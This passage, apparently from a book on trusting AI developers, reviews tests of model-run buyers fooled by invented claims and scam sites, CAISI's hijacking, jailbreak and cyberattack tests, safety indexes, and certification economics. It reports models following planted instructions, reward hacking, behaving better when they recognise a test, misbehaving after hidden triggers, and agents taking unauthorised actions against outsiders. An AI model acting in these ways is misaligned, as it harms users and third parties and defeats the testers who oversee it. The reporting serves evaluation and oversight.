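The obvious way to check a credential is to ask whoever issued it. If each of the 300 businesses claims two credentials and each takes five minutes to verify, the marketplace would need 50 hours to check them all. It could do this when businesses register, so that customers' agents wouldn't have to repeat the work. Michelin publishes its selections, so a claim to be one of them is easy to check. Customer reviews have no issuer to ask, so the marketplace would have to find out whether the reviewer had really bought a meal.

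### Newer tests of model-run buyers

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend skincare products. When a well-known brand and nine invented ones had identical ratings, prices and descriptions, the models chose the well-known brand in all 670 trials. Chu and Hou then added a marketing claim to an unknown brand's description and left the products otherwise equal. The table shows how often the unknown brand won with a claim. Without one, it won about 4% of the time.

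| Claim added to the unknown brand | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as an invented clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Popularity and user testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Limited supply | 0% | 32% | 1% |

Exaggerating claims of authority sometimes backfired. When the claims became more aggressive, Claude Sonnet chose the unknown brand only 9% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini chose it 93% of the time.

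These results are discouraging for honest newcomers. When one unknown brand invented evidence, the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine did so, it recovered to 94%. Once a competitor had begun inventing evidence, unknown brands that didn't do the same received no recommendations. An honest brand could still win with a slightly better customer rating, but it would need customers to get that rating.

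Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much money a claim like "Recommended by audio experts" is worth to a model. They showed models two equivalent pairs of headphones, added the claim to one, and raised that pair's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the claim offset a price increase of about 20%, or $26 on a $130 pair. For Claude Sonnet the figure was under 2%, partly because it was more sensitive to price. The same claim on a coffee machine was worth only about 2% to GPT-4o, so its effect did depend on whether the experts were relevant to the product.

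Buecheler and colleagues treated all the claims as true. But the models received only the text and could not verify it, so a false claim would have worked equally well.

The most recent test, *ScamWorld*, uses whole websites. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites that victims, authorities and others had reported, some with invented reviews and borrowed trust seals. Each scam site showed at least one warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over information. For about half, the researchers had to add the sign themselves, based on how that kind of fraud works. They also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites for comparison.

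Six current models tried to do ordinary tasks on these sites, such as buying a product or booking a rental. GPT-5.6 Luna completed the payment or other final step on 11% of the scam sites, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 18%, Kimi K3 on 23% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%, with the other two models in between. These results show that newer models still fall for fraud, but unlike the Magentic experiment, they don't separate the effect of false reviews and seals from that of everything else on a site.

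The same models did far better when Wu and colleagues simply asked them whether a site was legitimate, recognising between 88% and 100% of the scams. Agents carrying out a task sometimes noticed a suspicious condition and went ahead anyway, treating the user's request as permission to accept it.

An agent could therefore ask itself this question before each purchase. Suppose DeepSeek V4.1 Flash visits 1,000 sites, of which 10 are scams. At the rates in the study, it would fall for three or four of the scams without the check. With the check, it would recognise nearly all ten, but it would also reject about 59 legitimate sites, or 6%. The check is worthwhile if falling for a scam does more than about 18 times as much harm as missing a legitimate purchase. A person could review the roughly 70 rejected sites in about six hours, at five minutes each, and most of those purchases could then go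 ahead. The 6% comes from only 53 legitimate sites, so the true rate could be quite different.

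## Independent tests and ratings of frontier developers and models

Fake reviews and phone numbers do not affect the results when someone runs a model and records what it does. But a buyer who relies on someone else's test has to know what it measured and whether the tester had a reason to slant the results.

Any firm can try a model on its own work, but few can stage cyberattacks to see how it responds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's standards institute, NIST, is one source of evidence from such tests. It has tested several Chinese models from developers that many Western buyers have never dealt with.

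### What CAISI measured

| Models tested | What CAISI measured | Main comparison models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Capability, cost, resistance to attack, political bias | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | DeepSeek without its online service's filters; American settings not stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Capability, political censorship | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | Not stated |
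| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Capability, cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK's AISI) | Skill at cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 and the leading American models | Kimi's own on; filters around American closed models off |

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) used. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

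CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection through material that an agent reads. A dishonest supplier could do this to the firm with the contracts by planting an instruction in one of them. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on the American frontier models. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, so the rates could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%.

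Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service. If the American models kept their commercial filters, those filters may account for part of the gap.

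CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model solved 40% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but narrowly beat every other model on one mathematics test. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so a buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of that agreement.

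### How far behind is eight months?

By May 2026 CAISI was combining results from many benchmarks into one estimate of ability. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

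CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched models released only two months earlier. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks it reported. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, so private tests are often better evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

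Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so real attacks would usually be harder.

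In a second test, Kimi K3 ran code of its choice on the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. By the rule of 3/*n*, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%.

### Capability and conduct

Testers need different settings to measure capability and conduct. They switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse when they want to find the most it can do, but must leave them on to see how it will respond to customers and criminals. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers had switched off filters that the public versions of the American models have, so the comparison is about capability. They also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, which is a finding about conduct.

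CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports capability and security separately. The American models ran without their outer filters in the capability tests and as the public gets them in the security tests. GLM-5.2 had no added filters, like a copy that a firm might run itself. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective one in each situation, but none succeeded against GLM-5.2. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model worked better. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed models.

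GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers worded the request. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building attacks on software and had no overtly malicious wording. An employer could reasonably value this willingness in a security researcher's assistant, though a regulator might worry about who else would use it.

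The hijacking results matter most to the firm with the supplier contracts if it plans to run a model on its own machines. CAISI warns that its results may not apply to the developers' own services, especially on security.

### The tester's interests

NIST released the DeepSeek findings with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Supporting American leadership in AI is part of CAISI's job. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would build support for a bill against using DeepSeek on government devices. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's research for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

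A tester can mislead people without falsifying anything, by choosing which models to examine, what to look for and which results to publish. In America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. NIST's description of CAISI's work with American developers emphasises improving their products and keeping the government informed. The public may therefore hear more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, but NIST's summary mentions no similar test for US government narratives.

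CAISI's measurements still look sound. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it had the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check for mistakes in its setup. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, which a tester who wanted the model to look bad could have left out. Without it, the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

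CAISI has also published findings that don't fit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 results also show that a Chinese model can resist hijacking well. Other researchers can download these models and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

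A buyer can therefore rely on the numbers and ignore the politicians' conclusions. But an American model without a published report would not necessarily have done better.

### Testing before release

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, and some tests can take place in classified settings. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

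These five companies don't include Meta, Mistral, any Chinese developer or any small newcomer. CAISI can download an open-weight model without an agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then everyone else can download it too. A small company with a closed model may have no way to get a government test. Users of Crouton Alpha can't find out whether its maker is one of the five.

The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's role has since become less certain. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that CAISI had to take down its announcement shortly after publishing it, according to a person familiar with the matter. In June an executive order on AI and security gave CAISI no role and asked other agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026)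 reports that the White House finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the White House had not published it.

Budd wrote his letter after reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. CAISI did publish the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July. By November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and had published no new research. Its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, and critics feared that its findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

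Even voluntary testing can delay a release. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. A later public release suggests that officials found no reason to insist on a longer delay. But unless they publish what they tested, a buyer can't tell whether they looked at anything besides national security. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes bills that would let the US government block dangerous models, but Congress hasn't passed them.

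### Grading developers in the AI Safety Index

A government test covers one model, but a buyer may want to know how carefully the company works. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, publishes grades for this twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports, research and the companies' answers to a survey. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the six areas (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

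| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− |

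The ranking can change depending on which area a buyer looks at. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank below Meta overall but above it on current harms. No company scored higher than a D+ on existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. A buyer choosing a model to read contracts may care much less about that grade than a regulator does.

Ten of the 37 indicators directly concern information sharing, and disclosure affects the others too, because reviewers can't give credit for precautions they don't know about. A poor grade may therefore reflect a company's silence and not its conduct. The survey lets companies supply the missing information. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the previous edition. But a company can lie in a survey as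 easily as on its website, and reviewers may not be able to check its answers.

Companies also dispute some of the evidence. The 2026 edition mentions American allegations that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. A low grade based on such an allegation would be only as reliable as the allegation.

The grades reflect companies' conduct as well as their published promises. For example, reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. But as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

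### Scoring disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies only on what they disclose. For its third edition, published in December 2025, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals where its training data came from and how it monitors a model after release. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes a stage in which companies can clarify their practices, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes.

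IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, those two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies may not have become that much more secretive, since the researchers also made several indicators harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45.

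Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) stresses that the transparency score doesn't measure model quality. IBM could score well by disclosing almost everything about a mediocre model. DeepSeek and Meta both scored low despite publishing their models' weights.

Disclosure can still be indirect evidence of conduct if careless companies have more to hide. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all developers are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones disclose how they handle customers' data. A buyer who knows only whether a developer has disclosed this should put the chance that it is careful at 67% if it has and 25% if it hasn't. What the developer disclosed matters more, because it may have disclosed that it sells the data.

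### Comparing ratings with behaviour

Some ratings measure how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. These companies also lead the AI Safety Index, so a buyer may learn something about how models behave from the index's grades.

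A company's grade can be a poor guide to how its models perform on individual tests. Google DeepMind received a C. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the worst reward-hacking rates, at 62.8%, but its Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which could give it a reason to be lenient toward Nvidia, but an Nvidia model had the worst result on hidden instructions.

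### What a test can miss

Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models misbehaved only after a particular trigger. Such behavior is a serious problem for any tester. If a trigger appears in one ordinary document out of a million, a tester who tries 100,000 documents has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A criminal who knows the trigger can put it into a contract, so the low rate in testing would be no protection.

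Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. According to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed, OpenAI says newer models increasingly do this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real jobs but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 2%, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that wrong figure.

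Tests that resemble real work are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can also be dangerous. Agents that AISI had given real internet access took unauthorised actions against outsiders. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings or read the reasoning it writes before answering. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index doubted that this would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

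A result can also become outdated. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights since the assessment. Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop it from refusing requests. After such retraining, Kimi K3's tested skill at cyberattacks would be a better guide to what a criminal could do with it than any finding about its safeguards. The provider of a closed model can strengthen or weaken its safeguards without telling anyone.

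The firm with the contracts can avoid part of this problem by downloading the exact files CAISI tested and checking their hashes. It would still have to repeat the hijacking tests with its own instructions and tools, because an agent that can send email gives an attacker more to exploit than one that can only read.

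## Certification proposals and the trust placed in certifiers

Testing a model doesn't show what its provider does with customers' files, so the firm with the supplier contracts might also look for a certificate.

People can vouch for a developer or model based on whatever they know, but a certificate needs a published standard, a procedure for checking against it and a named certifier. If a certifier states that a developer meets a standard's requirement to delete customers' prompts within 30 days, the buyer can look up the standard and ask the certifier whether it made the statement.

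A certificate means little if buyers can't read the standard. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). If a developer truthfully told its customers that it had passed such a review, they still wouldn't know what the review required.

### Why good but unknown developers want a certificate

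In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car, or "lemon", offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls further.

The same can happen to AI developers without a record. Suppose a contract-reading service is worth £100,000 to a buyer if the developer is sound and £20,000 if it isn't. A sound developer spends £90,000 on providing the service and an unsound one spends £10,000. If 80% of developers are sound and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most

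0.8 × £100,000 + 0.2 × £20,000 = £84,000

Sound developers would lose £6,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then expect the remaining developers to be unsound and offer only £20,000. A well-known developer can avoid this by pointing to its record, but a newcomer needs somebody else to show that it is sound.

Suppose now that a certifier passes 95% of sound developers and 30% of unsound ones. If all of them apply, a developer with a certificate is sound with probability

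(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 93%

Buyers would then pay up to about £94,100, which leaves a sound developer with a profit of £4,100 before it pays for the certificate.

### When unsound developers apply more eagerly

This calculation assumes that sound and unsound developers are equally likely to apply, but the unsound ones have more to gain. A certificate lets an unsound developer charge £94,100 instead of £20,000, so even with only a 30% chance of passing, applying is worth about £22,200 on average. For a sound developer, a 95% chance of gaining £4,100 is worth about £3,900. If each developer makes one sale, a £5,000 application fee would deter the sound developers but not the unsound ones.

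If half of the applicants are unsound developers, a certified developer has only a 76% chance of being sound. That is lower than the 80% chance a buyer would have assumed for any developer before hearing of the certificate. The table shows how this could happen among 1,000 developers if all 200 unsound ones apply but only 200 of the 800 sound ones do.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
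| Certified | 190 | 60 | 76% |
| Applied and failed | 10 | 140 | 7% |
| Never applied | 600 | 0 | 100% |

The certifier's check raises the share of sound developers from 50% among applicants to 76% among those who pass. But buyers usually see only whether a developer has a certificate, and 81% of the 750 developers without one are sound. A buyer who insisted on a certificate would therefore do slightly worse than one who chose only developers without one. Publishing the names of applicants that failed would help buyers far more, though it might deter sound developers that worry about failing by mistake.

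A stricter check also helps. If half the applicants are unsound, a certificate means a 95% chance of soundness only if the certifier passes no more than 5% of the unsound ones.

### The TRUSTe study

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found that something like this had happened with website privacy seals. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal to show visitors.

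To learn how sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new e-mail address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million of the most visited sites with the lists of seal holders. The table includes a rival seal from BBBOnLine, an offshoot of the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about American companies.

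| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share that is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Neither popularity nor the type of web address explained the difference. TRUSTe's members also did worse when Edelman compared them only with other sites that had sign-up forms and downloads. Such sites might seek seals more often and have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, which could otherwise have explained the result.

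The results for BBBOnLine are less certain because they depend on three bad sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine members was negative, though this could be due to chance. The study is therefore much better evidence that TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign than that BBBOnLine's was a good one.

TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that their conduct hadn't changed. His explanation is that trustworthy companies founded the scheme and gave its seal a good reputation, which less scrupulous sites could exploit until users noticed.

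In checking applicants, TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own descriptions of their practices, whereas BBBOnLine required membership of a local bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe also rarely penalized sites. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising not to.

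TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, its practices or its site. That failure rate means little unless we know how many applicants deserved to fail, and a dishonest site can rewrite its privacy policy as easily as an honest one.

A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. A site could send hundreds of e-mails a week and still obey TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. Both points may be right. A buyer of AI could make the same mistake by treating an information security certificate as a sign that a model gives accurate answers.

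BBBOnLine's stricter checks led to a backlog of applications, and its privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

### Who would check AI developers

Governments, companies and standards bodies have proposed or set up several kinds of outside checks on AI developers. Few lead to a certificate in the strict sense. Most produce an audit report, which a buyer must read to learn how well the developer did.

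| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Who pays | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification firm | How an organisation manages its AI | The organisation | The certificate |
| California's SB 813 | Auditors that a state agency designates | The risks of an AI system or model | Usually the company under assessment | No penalty, but courts may consider the audit |
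| California's AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | Controls needed to comply with state law | Usually the company under audit | For auditors that break the rules, removal from the register |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | Compliance with the state's AI safety law | The developer | Fines for breaking the law |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether safety controls work as intended | Presumably the company | No legal penalty |
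| Anthropic's proposal | An independent evaluator | The developer's models and its report on their risks | Presumably the developer | Public criticism, and possibly a blocked release |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires them to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review their own performance, among other things. Certification firms check applicants against the standard and return for follow-up audits. The standard covers management and sets no minimum accuracy for any model, so a company with excellent procedures could be certified even if its product is mediocre. A certificate applies only to the activities listed on it, so buyers should check that these include the service they want to use.

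In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on auditors, neither of which certifies any AI system. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and decide how to suspend organisations that fall short. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

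A developer might hire an auditor anyway to protect itself in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 auditors must join a state register before selling audits of the controls an AI developer needs to comply with California law. They may not review their own work. They must describe what they did not examine and any important gaps in the evidence, which could be the most useful part of the report for a cautious buyer. But the law requires them to give the report only to the company they audited, so the buyer may never see it.

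In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual audits by independent third parties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers frontier-model developers with annual revenues above $500 million (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The law defines frontier models as those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Auditors must judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and identify any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version.

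Audits begin on 1 January 2028. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue, so bad publicity may be a bigger deterrent.

The Illinois law also lets each developer write its own safety framework, within limits, and then requires the developer to follow it. Two developers could therefore both pass their audits after making quite different promises, and a buyer comparing them would need to read their frameworks as well as the audit summaries. These documents might not help the firm with the supplier contracts, because the law mainly covers catastrophic risks.

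On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

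Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. They plan to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, one company's auditor might spend months attacking its safeguards while another's only reads the manuals, and both companies could claim to have met their commitments.

Anthropic published a more detailed proposal in June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Developers of advanced AI would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and question the company about them. It would then state in a published review whether it disagrees with the company's conclusions. Anthropic's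 chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should be able to block the release of models that fail.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic, without waiting for a law, to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators can notice things a visitor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly drop. But they may also become reluctant to embarrass people they work with every day. Anthropic's June proposal would let evaluators publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information, and this freedom may matter more than whether they work inside the company.

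Because audits can differ so much in depth, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, has proposed four AI assurance levels that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor the developer continuously and use methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them. A low level doesn't mean that a developer is unsafe, because the auditors may simply have had less access. The levels would at least let buyers distinguish a brief inspection from a thorough one.

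### Who vouches for the certifier

A buyer who has never heard of a developer may not have heard of its certifier either. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that even a rigorous evaluation can fall short if people don't trust the evaluator. The paper comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. It recommends that the bodies overseeing assurers (auditors and other outside evaluators) regularly test assurers' competence, keep public registers, handle complaints and publish the outcome of disciplinary cases. It also recommends giving these bodies access to client information, so that a careless auditor can't hide poor work behind a confidentiality agreement.

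California's register would do some of this. Auditors must disclose their methods and keep their evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The state can remove auditors that break the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the problem.

But buyers could mistake registration for a sign of quality. Auditors don't have to pass an examination to join the register, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law also requires auditors to show their registration number on every advertisement for these audits, and a buyer who sees the number there may never read the notice on the state's website.

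Competent auditors can still have a reason to be lenient, since the companies they assess usually pay them. Edelman notes that TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

An auditor can have a strong financial incentive to pass a client that should fail. If a client pays £50,000 a year and would stay for five years, the auditor could lose £250,000 by failing it. If an undeserved pass is discovered one time in ten, leniency is profitable unless the auditor expects to lose at least £2.5 million in fines, damages or other business when it is caught. A small auditor may not have that much to lose. Having a regulator assign auditors to companies would weaken the incentive, because a lenient auditor could no longer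 count on keeping the client.

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care, and publishing complaints about the sites they certify. He adds that similar lawsuits against credit-rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results. Partnership on AI recommends that auditors carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it may look closely at an auditor's methods before setting a price. But if it can't tell careful auditors from careless ones, the careful ones' premiums will help cover the others' mistakes.

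Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they assess, which usually pay better. An early version of AB 1405 barred them from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them only from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and join the company soon afterward.

The companies' lawyers may also influence what auditors write. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. Developers with this concern have a reason to prefer narrow audits and cautious wording. Having an auditor that the company cannot choose or dismiss is therefore more important when a frank report could do the company more damage.

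### Whether certification protects incumbents

Certification is often expensive, and the cost doesn't fall in proportion to the developer's size. A £200,000 audit would cost a developer with £1 million in annual revenue a fifth of that revenue, but would cost one with £500 million only 0.04%. If the law requires the audit, some small developers will never enter the market.

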